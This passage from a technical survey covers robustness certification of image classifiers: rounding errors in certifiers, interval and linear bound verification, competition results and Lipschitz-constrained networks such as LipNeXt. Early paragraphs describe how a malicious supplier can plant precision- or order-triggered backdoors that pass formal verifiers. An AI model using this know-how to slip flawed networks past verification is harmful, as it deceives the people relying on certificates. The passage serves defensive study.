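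How much floating-point error matters in practice depends on who supplied the network. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) tested a formally verified certifier that calculates in exact fractions. It certifies an image if the winning score leads every other score by more than Lε, where ε is the radius and L limits how fast the lead can shrink as the image changes. For three ordinarily trained networks, Murray found false certificates only at l2 radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the normal radii of 0.14 to 0.3, a search around every certified test image found none. In 16-bit arithmetic, false certificates appeared at radii of up to 0.009, so lower precision narrows the safety margin considerably.

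Murray then acted as a malicious supplier. He added a million to every value in the last hidden layer of a digit classifier and subtracted the effect in the next layer. With real numbers, the two steps almost exactly cancel and L stays the same. In single precision, neighbouring numbers near a million are about 0.06 apart, so rounding errors hide small differences between scores. The network's accuracy barely fell, from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still issued certificates for 9,549 of 10,000 test images. For 24 of these, Murray found an image within the certified radius that the network labelled differently. With the same change to a CIFAR-10 classifier, he found 370 false certificates, 7.9% of those issued. Both counts are minimums, because a more thorough search could find more.

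The remedy is to require a larger lead. Murray calculates how far rounding could shift the scores, both for the image itself and for any image within the radius, and adds these amounts to Lε. The new check rejected all the known false certificates. Certified accuracy fell only from 95.40% to 95.17% on the digit classifier, but from 35.95% to 16.96% on CIFAR-10. Measuring the actual rounding errors with a second, 64-bit run raised the CIFAR-10 figure to 27.52%. The bounds on rounding error grow with the size of the input, which for colour photographs is large compared with the radius. The check certified no images in 16-bit arithmetic.

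Szász and colleagues showed that a malicious supplier can do much worse. They hid a backdoor in a digit classifier and switched it on with small sums like the one above, whose results depend on the precision or order of calculation. One network was 98.11% accurate in 32-bit arithmetic and 0.11% accurate in 64-bit. Another, running on a graphics processor, was 0.11% accurate when it processed one image at a time and 98.11% accurate when it processed ten.

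Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers. All eight missed the precision backdoor and the hardest of three backdoors based on order, although none of the eight computing environments they tried triggered that order-based backdoor. Every verifier caught the easiest of the three. The verifiers had correctly bounded the real-number function, which the researchers call theoretical soundness. Practical soundness requires covering every output the deployed network could produce.

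They offer no practically sound verifier and expect that such a verifier would need strong assumptions about the computer. Interval arithmetic is enough if the deployed network always uses the same order of operations, precision and rounding rules, and the verifier follows them exactly. Parallel processors often vary the order from run to run, so developers would have to prevent this. Fixed-point arithmetic, which keeps a set number of digits after the point, is another option because its rounding error has a known limit. Murray's bound on rounding error holds for any order of addition, but it assumes a known precision and so far covers only simple networks of fully connected layers.

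## Certificates computed by bounding every layer of a network

A neural network turns an image into class scores through a sequence of simple layers. A verifier can work through the network layer by layer, calculating limits on each layer's output that hold for every allowed image. This approach suits l-infinity changes best, because the allowed images then form a box in which every pixel value lies within ε of its original.

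Linear layers and ReLU layers do most of the network's computation. A linear layer multiplies its inputs by weights and adds the results to a constant. A ReLU, or rectified linear unit, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves all others unchanged. To certify an image, the verifier calculates a lower bound on the margin by which the predicted class beats each other class. If every bound is above zero, no allowed change to the image can alter the predicted class.

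### Interval bound propagation

The cheapest method is interval bound propagation (IBP), which gives every number in the network a lower and an upper limit. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, describe the calculation in terms of each interval's centre and radius, which is half its width:

1. At the input, each centre is the original pixel value and each radius is ε.
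2. A linear layer with weights W and constants b turns the centres c into Wc + b, exactly as it would for a single image. It turns the radii r into |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights.
3. A ReLU replaces any negative limit with zero.
4. Repeating steps 2 and 3 up to the last layer gives limits on the scores, and from these a lower limit on each margin.

Bounding every layer takes about as much computation as running the network twice. The bounds are exact for a single linear layer, because an attacker can push every input in its worst direction at once. They stop being exact when a later layer combines several neurons.

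Interval bound propagation (IBP) can give loose bounds because it does not track how neurons vary together. Suppose an input x lies between −1 and 1, two neurons both compute x + 1, and the output is their difference. Each neuron lies between 0 and 2, so a ReLU would not change its value. The output is always 0, but IBP gives the interval [−2, 2] because it combines the lowest value of one neuron with the highest value of the other. In a deep network, such errors accumulate from layer to layer.

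### Linear bounds

Linear relaxation avoids this error by keeping a formula for each neuron. Both neurons in the example have the formula x + 1, so their difference is (x + 1) − (x + 1), which is exactly 0.

ReLUs make the formulas inexact. Suppose the input z of a ReLU lies between l and u, where l is negative and u is positive. No single straight line matches the ReLU over this range, so the verifier encloses it between two lines. The upper line is u(z − l)/(u − l), which touches the ReLU at both ends of the range. The lower line is αz, where α can be any number from 0 to 1. For the range [−1, 1], the upper line is (z + 1)/2, which is 0.5 above the ReLU at z = 0. If z cannot change sign, the ReLU is a straight line over the range, so it can be represented exactly.

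CROWN, a method that Zhang, Weng and colleagues introduced in 2018, uses these lines to work backwards from the margin to the image:

1. Find a range for the input of every ReLU, one layer at a time.
2. Write the margin as a weighted sum of the outputs of the last ReLU layer.
3. Replace each output with its lower line if its weight is positive and with its upper line if its weight is negative. The new formula can never exceed the true margin.
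4. Substitute the formula of the preceding linear layer, and repeat until only pixel values remain. The result has the form a·x + k.
5. Calculate the lowest value of this formula in the box, which is a·x₀ + k minus ε times the sum of the absolute values of a, where x₀ is the original image.

The last step is the worst-case attack on a linear classifier. Every choice of the slopes α gives a valid lower bound, so a later version called α-CROWN adjusts them all by gradient ascent to raise the bound.

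### Branch and bound

Splitting a problem into cases can close the remaining gaps. If we cut the range [−1, 1] at zero, the ReLU is a straight line on each piece, equal to 0 on [−1, 0] and to z on [0, 1], so the gap of 0.5 disappears.

Branch and bound applies this idea to one neuron after another. α,β-CROWN, the leading verifier of this kind, combines it with the linear bounds:

1. Attack the image. If the attack succeeds, the answer is "not robust".
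2. Calculate the linear bounds. If every margin is positive, the answer is "robust".
3. Otherwise, choose a ReLU whose input z can have either sign and create one subproblem for z ≥ 0 and another for z ≤ 0.
4. Calculate new bounds for both. Discard a subproblem if its margins are all positive, and split it again if they are not.
5. Stop when no subproblems remain, when a counterexample appears or when time runs out. In the last case the answer is "unknown".

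The β in the name is a non-negative multiplier that lets the verifier use the condition defining a subproblem. Where z ≥ 0, subtracting βz from the margin cannot raise it, so the minimum of the new formula over the whole box is still a valid lower limit for this subproblem. A well-chosen β raises that limit. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) add that the verifier runs on graphics processors and uses extra constraints to tighten the bounds.

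### Why exact verification is hard

With enough time, branch and bound settles every case, apart from rounding errors. The time needed can be enormous, because k ReLUs whose inputs can have either sign give up to 2^k combinations of signs, or about 10³⁰ for 100 ReLUs.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Their proof turns logic puzzles into networks. A typical puzzle is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c)) equals 1 when the clause holds and 0 otherwise. A network can add up these expressions for all the clauses, using a few more ReLUs to rule out values between 0 and 1. The total can then reach the number of clauses only if the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that could always determine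 quickly whether the total can reach this number would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly.

Unless P equals NP, no complete verifier can have a running time that grows only polynomially with network size in the worst case. In the 2026 competition, however, α,β-CROWN solved all 100 networks built from random puzzles with up to 100 variables. The theorem does not predict the size at which verifying image classifiers becomes impractical, so experiments are needed to find it.

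### Proved limits of the bounds

Two networks can compute the same function and have very different bounds. A network that outputs the constant 0 computes the same function as the toy network above, but has exact intervals. Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2020) proved a more general result in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*: for any continuous function on a bounded region, some ReLU network approximates it as closely as desired and has nearly exact interval bounds. But the network may be impractically large, and the theorem does not provide a way to train it.

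Exactness is harder to achieve. In *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (2021), the same three researchers proved that for any network that classifies just three points, some true specification about those points cannot be proved with intervals. The two theorems are compatible because the first lets us choose a network to suit the function, while the second concerns a specification chosen after the network is fixed.

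Linear bounds can also overestimate a network's output. Suppose a network computes the larger of two numbers, x and y, as x + ReLU(y − x), with both numbers between 0 and 1. Since y − x ranges over [−1, 1], the upper line gives the bound x + (y − x + 1)/2, which reaches 1.5 when both numbers are 1, although the true maximum is 1. No other relaxation of this ReLU alone gives a tighter bound, because the line already meets the ReLU at both ends of the range. Bounding the cases y ≤ x and y ≥ x separately gives exactly 1.

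Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) proved in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that a large family of methods, all of which relax each neuron separately, can do no better than the solution of one optimization problem. They used more than 22 processor-years to solve this problem exactly for networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The solutions closed little of the gap between what verifiers could certify and what attacks could break. The theorem applies to the whole family, but the gap was measured only on particular small networks.

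*Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2024) proved that for some simple functions of several inputs, no ReLU network design gives exact bounds, even under the best single-neuron relaxation. Mao, Zhang and Vechev later extended the result to methods that relax several neurons together. Branch and bound avoids these limits, but its running time can be exponential.

### Certified training

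The bounds are usually too loose to be useful on networks that were not trained for certification. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* describes an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network that kept 72.41% accuracy under AutoAttack at 2/255. With up to 1,000 seconds per image, a verifier certified none of the first ten images.

Certified training produces networks that are easier to verify. The usual training loss is low when the correct class leads the others by a wide margin. Certified training computes this loss from the lower bounds on the margins, so it is at least as high as the loss under the worst allowed perturbation. Reducing it makes the network more robust and tightens the bounds. Training against the full perturbation from the start is unstable, so developers usually begin with ordinary training and increase ε gradually.

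Intervals are the loosest of the common bounds, yet training with them gives the best networks. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, attributes this to their relative smoothness and continuity. CROWN, for example, often gives the lower line a slope of 1 if the positive part of the range is longer and 0 if the negative part is. A tiny change in the weights can shift a range from [−1, 1.01] to [−1, 0.99], which makes the slope jump from 1 to 0. Training relies on gradients, which are a poor guide near such jumps, whereas interval limits change continuously with the weights. Training with intervals also leads to weights for which the intervals are fairly tight, an effect that training with tighter methods does not have.

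Keeping intervals narrow lowers accuracy because it restricts what the network can learn. Recent methods therefore combine interval bounds with attacks. MTL-IBP uses a weighted average of the certified loss and the loss on an attacked image. SABR finds an attacked image and calculates intervals for a small box around it, rather than for all allowed changes. These losses may underestimate the worst case, but the certificates remain valid because a verifier checks the finished network against the full set of changes.

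Two newer methods also use an adversarially trained network as a teacher. De Palma's CC-Dist trains the new network to reproduce the teacher's internal features, while AD-CERT, from the paper on adversarial distillation, trains it to match the teacher's class probabilities on attacked images. At 2/255, AD-CERT's network is 9.5 percentage points less accurate than its teacher on clean images and 4.0 points less accurate under AutoAttack, but the verifier can certify 65.08% of the test images.

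### The best certified accuracies

The table compares clean and certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. All the networks except SortNet use ReLUs. The last MTL-IBP row describes networks that Kaulen contributed to the 2026 competition.

| Training method | Clean, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Clean, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49% | 55.99% | 48.51% | 35.28% |
| SABR | 77.86% | 63.61% | 52.71% | 35.34% |
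| MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 64.41% | 54.28% | 35.41% |
| CC-Dist | 81.55% | 64.60% | 55.13% | 35.52% |
| AD-CERT | 79.21% | 65.08% | 53.69% | 35.84% |
| MTL-IBP, competition networks | 83.54% | 66.04% | 57.19% | 35.49% |
| SortNet | 67.72% | 56.94% | 54.84% | 40.39% |

The highest certified accuracy at 2/255 is 66.04%, just below the doubtful upper limit of 67.49% that Zhang and Sun derived from ambiguous labels. At 8/255 the highest is 40.39%, achieved by SortNet, whose design limits how much it can amplify an l-infinity change. The best ReLU network at this radius reaches 35.84%, about half a percentage point more than plain IBP.

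Kaulen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion when they tuned four methods with the same automated search. At 8/255 the differences between the methods were modest, and even plain IBP gave some of the best combinations of clean and certified accuracy. They also found that published figures are too optimistic, because researchers commonly choose training settings by their results on the test images. When Kaulen and colleagues instead chose the settings using a separate fifth of the training images, test results were worse in every comparison.

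A better verifier would make little difference at 8/255. AD-CERT's network has 36.69% accuracy under AutoAttack, so even a perfect verifier could add at most 0.85 points to its certified accuracy, and larger gains require better networks.

At 2/255 the verifier matters more. For the network with 66.04% certified accuracy, α,β-CROWN timed out on another 6.58% of the test images, even with 1,000 seconds for each. A wider version of the network had 60.28% certified accuracy, and α,β-CROWN timed out on 14.33% of images. The robust accuracy of the narrower network is therefore between 66.04% and 72.62%, and that of the wider one is between 60.28% and 74.61%. The wider network could be more robust, but its size makes this harder to prove.

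Verification on this scale is also slow. Checking the best MTL-IBP networks at 2/255 took Kaulen and colleagues 1,311 hours with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Reducing the limit to 100 seconds cut this to 208 hours and did not change which networks were best.

The method has not scaled to large photographs in the same way. The usual test after CIFAR-10 is Tiny ImageNet, whose images are 64 × 64 pixels. A wide competition network has the best certified accuracy on that dataset, 28.35% for changes of 1/255.

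### The verification competitions

Since 2020, an annual competition has compared verifiers on equally expensive hardware. Each test case consists of a network, a property to prove and a time limit. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, and a wrong answer loses 150. α,β-CROWN won in 2025, when seven tools took part in the ranking on 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). It won again in 2026 against 12 other tools.

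In the 2026 regular track, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of 3,373 instances (94%), proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 92%. A deliberately simple tool that only attacks the network and then calculates linear bounds settled 46%. The gap gives an idea of how much branch and bound contributes.

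Almost a third of the instances behind the 94% concern sentence classifiers with 30 inputs and about 4,000 parameters, so the figure is not a success rate for image classifiers. On the other hand, the organizers of several image benchmarks had removed cases that simple bounds could already prove, which lowers the figure. The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on a selection of image networks from both tracks.

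| Networks | Input values that can vary | Parameters | Proved | Counterexample | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 ResNets | 3,072 | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Tiny ImageNet ResNet | 9,408 | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| CIFAR-10 vision transformers | 3,072 | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| VGG16 for ImageNet | 150,528 | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| German traffic signs | 2,700–12,288 | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
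| Chinese traffic-sign detector | 2 | 100,000 | 11 | 28 | 0 |
| Collins Aerospace network | 1.2 million | 1.8 million | 0 | 6 | 0 |

VGG16 has the largest images for which the verifier produced proofs. Its 18 properties range from changes to a single pixel to changes to all 150,528 values, but Ladner and colleagues do not give the size of the changes. Proofs for tiny changes or a few pixels would be weak evidence that ImageNet classifiers are robust at the usual radii. The Collins Aerospace network has even larger inputs, but all six of its results are counterexamples, which are much easier to check than proofs.

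Eight of the 13 tools received penalties in the regular track. The published count combines wrong answers with missing or invalid counterexamples, so it does not show how many false proofs there were. Agate, an unfinished tool with a bug in its counterexample output, had 955 penalties. NeuralSAT had 94 and nnenum had 58. α,β-CROWN had one, on a benchmark whose networks contain counterexamples designed to escape standard attacks.

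False proofs can also go unnoticed, because the competition organizers accept a proof unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. On the vision transformers, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN. These proofs may be correct, but the benchmark's organizers had already removed every image for which a strong attack succeeded, so a false proof would probably have escaped detection. ACT received ten penalties on other benchmarks. The competition organizers hope eventually to require proofs that an independent program can check.

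### Traffic-sign networks

Of the competition's benchmarks, the German traffic-sign benchmark is the closest to a driving task. Eraşcu and Postovan trained three networks to recognize 43 kinds of sign in images of 30 × 30, 48 × 48 and 64 × 64 pixels. The networks are binarized, meaning most of their weights and intermediate values are −1 or +1, so that they can run on small, low-power computers. The two larger networks classify more than 95% of the German test images correctly.

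For each network, Eraşcu and Postovan chose three images at random and five l-infinity radii from 1 to 15, apparently in grey levels, for a total of 45 instances. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of them, Vibecheck for 22 and PyRAT for one. No tool proved any instance robust, even at the smallest radius.

At least 80% of the instances are therefore not robust, and the other nine are unresolved. Binarized networks are particularly hard to verify because each neuron's output jumps from −1 to +1 when its input passes zero, and straight lines bound such a jump only loosely. The networks also appear to have had no adversarial or certified training. Three images per network are too few to estimate certified accuracy, and the result does not show how well certified training would work on traffic signs.

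On the Chinese traffic-sign detector, α,β-CROWN and three other tools settled all 39 instances, with 11 proofs and 28 counterexamples. Only two input values can vary in this benchmark, so a verifier can cut the allowed range into very small pieces and check each one. This is infeasible for the 64 × 64 German signs, because halving each of the 12,288 ranges once would produce about 10³⁶⁹⁹ pieces.

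## Certificates from networks with limited sensitivity

Certifying an image by bounding every layer can take many minutes for a large network. If the network has a known Lipschitz constant, a certificate takes only one ordinary run of the network and a division, because the constant limits the network's sensitivity around every image. These networks have the highest published ImageNet accuracy with deterministic certificates, but they misclassify many more unaltered photographs than ordinary networks do.

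### The certificate

Suppose a network gives every class a score and has Lipschitz constant L in the l2 norm. Changing the image by a distance r then moves the list of scores by a distance of at most L·r. Let M be the lead of the top score over the next. The shortest move that erases this lead lowers the top score by M/2 and raises the next by M/2, and its length is √(M²/4 + M²/4) = M/√2. The answer therefore cannot change until L·r reaches M/√2, which gives a certified radius of

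M / (√2 · L)

With a lead of 0.5 and a constant of 1, the certified radius is 0.354, or 90/255. Papers on these networks usually report results at l2 radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, which require leads of 0.20, 0.40 and 0.60, so a lead of 0.5 is enough for the first two.

These fractions describe much smaller changes than the l-infinity limits in earlier sections, although they look similar. An l2 change of 36/255 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image moves each value by 0.65 grey levels, and the same change spread over a 224 × 224 colour image moves each value by 0.09.

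The formula gives the exact distance to the decision boundary only if the lead shrinks at the full rate of √2·L all the way there. The certificate understates the network's robustness where the network is less sensitive than L allows.

### Why an ordinary network gives no useful certificate

Each layer acts on the output of the one before it, so the product of the layers' constants is an upper bound on the constant of the whole network. If each of fifty layers can magnify a change by a factor of up to 1.5, the bound is 1.5⁵⁰, or about 6 × 10⁸. Even a lead of 10 gives a certified radius of only about 10⁻⁸.

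The true constant can be much lower than this bound, because successive layers rarely magnify the same direction most. But a better estimate would still give an ordinary network only a small certified radius. Brau and colleagues measured how a 56-layer network's lead changed between a CIFAR-10 image and the decision boundary. The lead fell from 10.2 to zero within a distance of about 0.07, so the network's constant is at least 100 and no valid certificate for the image could exceed 0.07. A network built to have a constant of 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24 for the same image.

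Dividing all the scores by L after training reduces the constant to 1, but it also divides the lead by L, so the radius stays the same. Developers therefore have to limit the constant during training.

### Three ways to limit the constant

The usual design gives every layer a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so their product is also at most 1. Such networks are called 1-Lipschitz. For a linear layer, the constant is the largest singular value of its weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector.

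Dividing a weight matrix by its largest singular value is enough for a certificate, but it can make the network hard to train. If 32 layers each halve the signal in some direction, less than a billionth of it remains. To avoid this, *LipSSD* (2026), a paper on 1-Lipschitz object detectors, keeps all the singular values close to 1. Orthogonal matrices have singular values of exactly 1, so they rotate or reflect vectors without changing their length. Many networks also replace the ReLU with MaxMin, which sorts pairs of values and also preserves length.

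Developers have three ways to keep weight matrices orthogonal or nearly so. The oldest adds a penalty to the training loss, typically the sum of the squared entries of WᵀW − I, where I is the identity matrix. This sum is zero only if W is orthogonal. Because training must also reduce the classification loss, W ends up only close to orthogonal, and the developer still has to calculate its actual Lipschitz constant. This is usually done by power iteration, which approaches the largest singular value from below. Brau and colleagues point out that stopping it early makes the constant too small and the certified radius too large.

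Parameterization avoids this problem by training a free matrix V and calculating the layer's weights from it. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, use the map

W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

If V is the single column (1, 2), then VᵀV = 5 and W has the rows (0.6, −0.8) and (−0.8, −0.6). W maps (1, 2) to (−1, −2) and leaves the perpendicular vector (2, −1) unchanged, so it is a reflection and preserves every length. Ordinary gradient steps can change V freely while W remains orthogonal.

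Some other maps rely on approximations. Lai and colleagues note that cutting off an infinite series can leave a layer with a Lipschitz constant above 1, and they found that another method lost orthogonality for some starting weights. The AOL layers in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks* (Prach and Lampert, 2022) require less computation. They rescale the weights so that the constant is provably at most 1, and training then brings the matrices close to orthogonal.

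All these maps add computation to every training step. For convolutions, which apply the same small pattern of weights at every position in an image, the map of Lai and colleagues also requires a Fourier transform and arithmetic with complex numbers.

The third approach builds the constraint into the optimizer. Training starts with an orthogonal matrix W, and each update multiplies W by another orthogonal matrix, which keeps it orthogonal. The optimizer removes the part of the gradient that would break orthogonality. It uses the rest to form a matrix A with small entries and Aᵀ = −A, which makes exp(A) orthogonal, and then replaces W with W·exp(A). In two dimensions, A has the rows (0, −t) and (t, 0), and exp(A) is a rotation by the angle t. According to Brau and colleagues, no known method of this kind works directly on convolutions.

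### Attention

Transformers, which now dominate image recognition, rely on attention layers. A transformer divides an image into patches and represents each patch by a list of numbers. An attention layer replaces each list with a weighted average over all patches, using weights that depend on the products of the lists. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proved that this operation has no finite Lipschitz constant if its inputs can be arbitrarily large.

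For example, suppose three patches have the values 0, t and −t, and patch i gives patch j a weight proportional to exp(xᵢxⱼ). The first patch weights all three equally, so its output is 0. Changing its value from 0 to a small positive number e shifts weight from −t to t, and the output moves by about (2t² + 1)/3 times e. This factor is 67 for t = 10 and 6,667 for t = 100, and it grows without limit as t increases.

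Pixel values are limited, so a bound exists for images if the earlier layers are also bounded, but it grows with the range of the inputs. Kim and colleagues proposed replacing the products between patches with squared distances. This makes the constant finite, but their l2 bound still grows slightly faster than the square root of the number of patches.

So far, neither approach has produced competitive certificates. *CertViT* (2023) reports that simply forcing a low Lipschitz constant on a vision transformer leaves both clean and certified accuracy very low. In *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (2023), transformers with bounded attention did no better on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 than LiResNet, the paper's own convolutional network.

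The difficulty is even clearer for text. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with a bound below 10 that predicted 21.2% of the next words or word fragments correctly. Matching the 39.4% accuracy of an unconstrained model raised the bound to 10²⁶⁴. The values inside that network never exceeded 160 on a large test batch, so it operates far from the worst case that the bound describes, but a certificate still has to use the bound.

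### LipNeXt

*LipShiFT* (2025) replaced attention with a simple shift of values between neighbouring positions. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, combined a similar shift with orthogonal updates and scaled the result to 2 billion parameters. Their network holds a list of values, called channels, at each position in the image. Each of its blocks performs five steps:

1. Add a learned number to all channels at each position, so that later steps can tell positions apart.
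2. Multiply the channels at each position by an orthogonal matrix R.
3. Shift a sixteenth of the channels one position up, and equal shares down, left and right. Values that leave one edge re-enter at the opposite edge.
4. Multiply by Rᵀ and then by a second orthogonal matrix, and add constants.
5. Replace three quarters of the channels with their absolute values.

None of these steps can increase the distance between two images. After the last block, the network pools each channel into one number, the square root of the sum of its squared values over all positions. This pooling cannot increase distances either.

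Hu and colleagues justify the shifts with a theorem about convolutions that treat each channel separately and wrap around at the edges. Such a convolution preserves all distances only if it has a single non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1, which makes it a shift with a possible change of sign. Convolutions that mix channels can preserve distances in other ways, as those of Lai and colleagues do, so the theorem does not show that shifts are the best choice. However, shifts take little computation, and removing them from a CIFAR-10 version of the network lowered its clean accuracy from 85.0% to 62.2%.

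Calculating exp(A) exactly at every step would be slow, so for the smallest updates Hu and colleagues use I + A + A²/2, which stretches a vector by less than one part in five million. These errors could add up over many steps, so an exact correction restores orthogonality at the end of each epoch, or pass through the training data.

Rounding is a larger concern. Hu and colleagues train in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with two to three significant digits. Brau and colleagues warn that the certificate then depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline. Murray's rounding check, which covers simpler networks, certified no images in 16-bit arithmetic.

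### Certified accuracy on ImageNet and CIFAR-10

The table compares LipNeXt with two earlier convolutional networks on ImageNet. BRONet is the network of Lai and colleagues, and "generated" means that training also used images from a generative model. Hu and colleagues trained a separate LipNeXt network for each radius, so no single network achieved all the results in a LipNeXt row.

| Network | Parameters | Clean, trained for 36/255 | Certified, 36/255 | Clean, trained for 1 | Certified, 1 |
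|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 45.6% | 35.0% | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| BRONet | 86 million | 49.3% | 37.6% | – | – |
| BRONet, generated | 86 million | 52.3% | 40.7% | – | – |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 55.9% | 40.3% | 40.2% | 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% | 41.0% | 22.4% |

As of December 2026, no later deterministic result appears to exceed these figures. The gain at radius 1 is large, but the only comparison is with a much smaller network. At 36/255, Hu and colleagues claim an improvement of 3 percentage points, but their table shows a lead of only 0.5 points over BRONet with generated images. LipNeXt used no generated images but had 23 times as many parameters.

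Training is fast for networks of this size. On eight H100 processors, an epoch took 8.9 minutes for the network with a billion parameters and 10.5 minutes for BRONet.

On CIFAR-10, the margins over earlier networks are also modest:

| Network | Parameters | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 136 million | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| LiResNet | 83 million | 81.0% | 69.8% | 56.3% | 42.9% |
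| BRONet | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| Lai and colleagues' layers, generated | 68 million | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt, generated | 256 million | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| LipNeXt, generated | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

The best certified accuracy at an l2 radius of 108/255 (about 0.42) is 55.8%. The adversarially trained transformer of Wu and colleagues kept 86.06% accuracy under attack at the larger radius of 0.5. Because the networks differ, the 30-point gap combines the accuracy lost by limiting the Lipschitz constant with any overestimate of robustness due to weak attacks.

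### How accuracy grows with size

Hu and colleagues also varied the number of blocks (depth) and channels (width). They certified at radius 1 and, to save computation, used 400 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, which makes the task easier.

| Varied | Depth | Width | Clean | Certified, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Width | 32 | 1,024 | 40.5% | 22.9% |
| | 32 | 1,456 | 43.5% | 24.5% |
| | 32 | 2,048 | 45.8% | 26.2% |
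| | 32 | 2,896 | 48.5% | 28.2% |
| | 32 | 4,096 | 51.7% | 30.0% |
| Depth | 8 | 2,048 | 30.7% | 22.4% |
| | 16 | 2,048 | 43.5% | 24.7% |
| | 32 | 2,048 | 45.8% | 26.2% |
| | 64 | 2,048 | 47.0% | 26.9% |
| | 128 | 2,048 | 47.5% | 26.8% |
| Both, 1 billion parameters | 8 | 8,192 | 49.5% | 28.6% |
| | 16 | 5,792 | 50.4% | 29.2% |
| | 32 | 4,096 | 51.7% | 30.0% |
| | 64 | 2,896 | 51.2% | 29.6% |
| | 128 | 2,048 | 50.1% | 28.9% |

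Each increase in width doubles the number of parameters and adds 1.6 to 2.0 points of certified accuracy, with no sign of levelling off. Extra depth helps little beyond 32 blocks. The table lists the network with 128 blocks and 2,048 channels twice, with certified accuracies of 26.8% and 28.9%, and the discrepancy is unexplained. It is larger than any difference among the five networks with a billion parameters, so their ranking is doubtful.

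On the full ImageNet task, doubling the parameters from 1 to 2 billion raised certified accuracy by 1.3 points at radius 1 and 0.9 points at radius 36/255. If every further doubling added 0.9 points, raising certified accuracy at radius 36/255 from 41.2% to 50% would require a network nearly 900 times as large. Two networks are too few for a reliable forecast, but closing the gap through size alone looks likely to require a great deal of computation.

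### Why clean accuracy falls

A network that reacts weakly to its input can still draw complicated boundaries between classes. In *Pay attention to your loss*, Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) showed that dividing the scores of any ordinary network by its Lipschitz constant gives a 1-Lipschitz function with the same answers, so the constraint excludes no decision boundary. They also trained a 1-Lipschitz network to 99.96% accuracy on CIFAR-100 images with random labels, which requires an extremely irregular boundary.

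Certified accuracy requires both the right decision boundary and a sufficient margin between the correct class's score and the others. For two classes, the best possible 1-Lipschitz score is the distance to the boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other, which gives exact certificates. However, if two classes come closer together than twice the desired radius, no function can certify every image in both at that radius.

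Some network designs also cannot approximate every 1-Lipschitz function. *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations* (2023) gives a simple zigzag function that AOL networks with ReLU, MaxMin or absolute value activations could not fit. Brau and colleagues describe proofs that some designs can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function with a single output, but the question remains open for several outputs, which a classifier with many classes needs. In practice, the choice of activation seems to matter little for LipNeXt, where switching between absolute values and MaxMin changed clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by at most 0.6 points.

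The training loss has a much larger effect. For two classes, the standard loss is log(1 + exp(−τs)), where s is the score, which is positive when the answer is right, and τ is a scale factor called the temperature. At the usual τ = 1, a score of 0.35 has a loss of 0.53 and a score of −0.35 has a loss of 0.88, so training can reduce the loss considerably by raising scores that are already positive. At τ = 20, the two losses are 0.001 and 7, so training reduces the loss almost entirely by correcting mistakes.

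Training can reduce an ordinary network's loss by increasing its weights, which has the same effect as raising τ. The Lipschitz limit prevents this in a 1-Lipschitz network, so the developer has to choose τ. With a suitable value, a small 1-Lipschitz network by Béthune and colleagues reached 88.2% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, but this value also made the leads, and therefore the certificates, smaller.

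Chiron and colleagues treat the choice of τ as a choice of Lipschitz constant, since multiplying the scores by τ multiplies the constant by the same factor. They adjust the constant during training until the network's confidence matches how often it is right. In one experiment this happened at a constant of about 32, and that network was much more accurate than a 1-Lipschitz one trained with the same loss. This gives developers a rule for choosing a compromise between accuracy and certified radius, but it does not remove the conflict between them.

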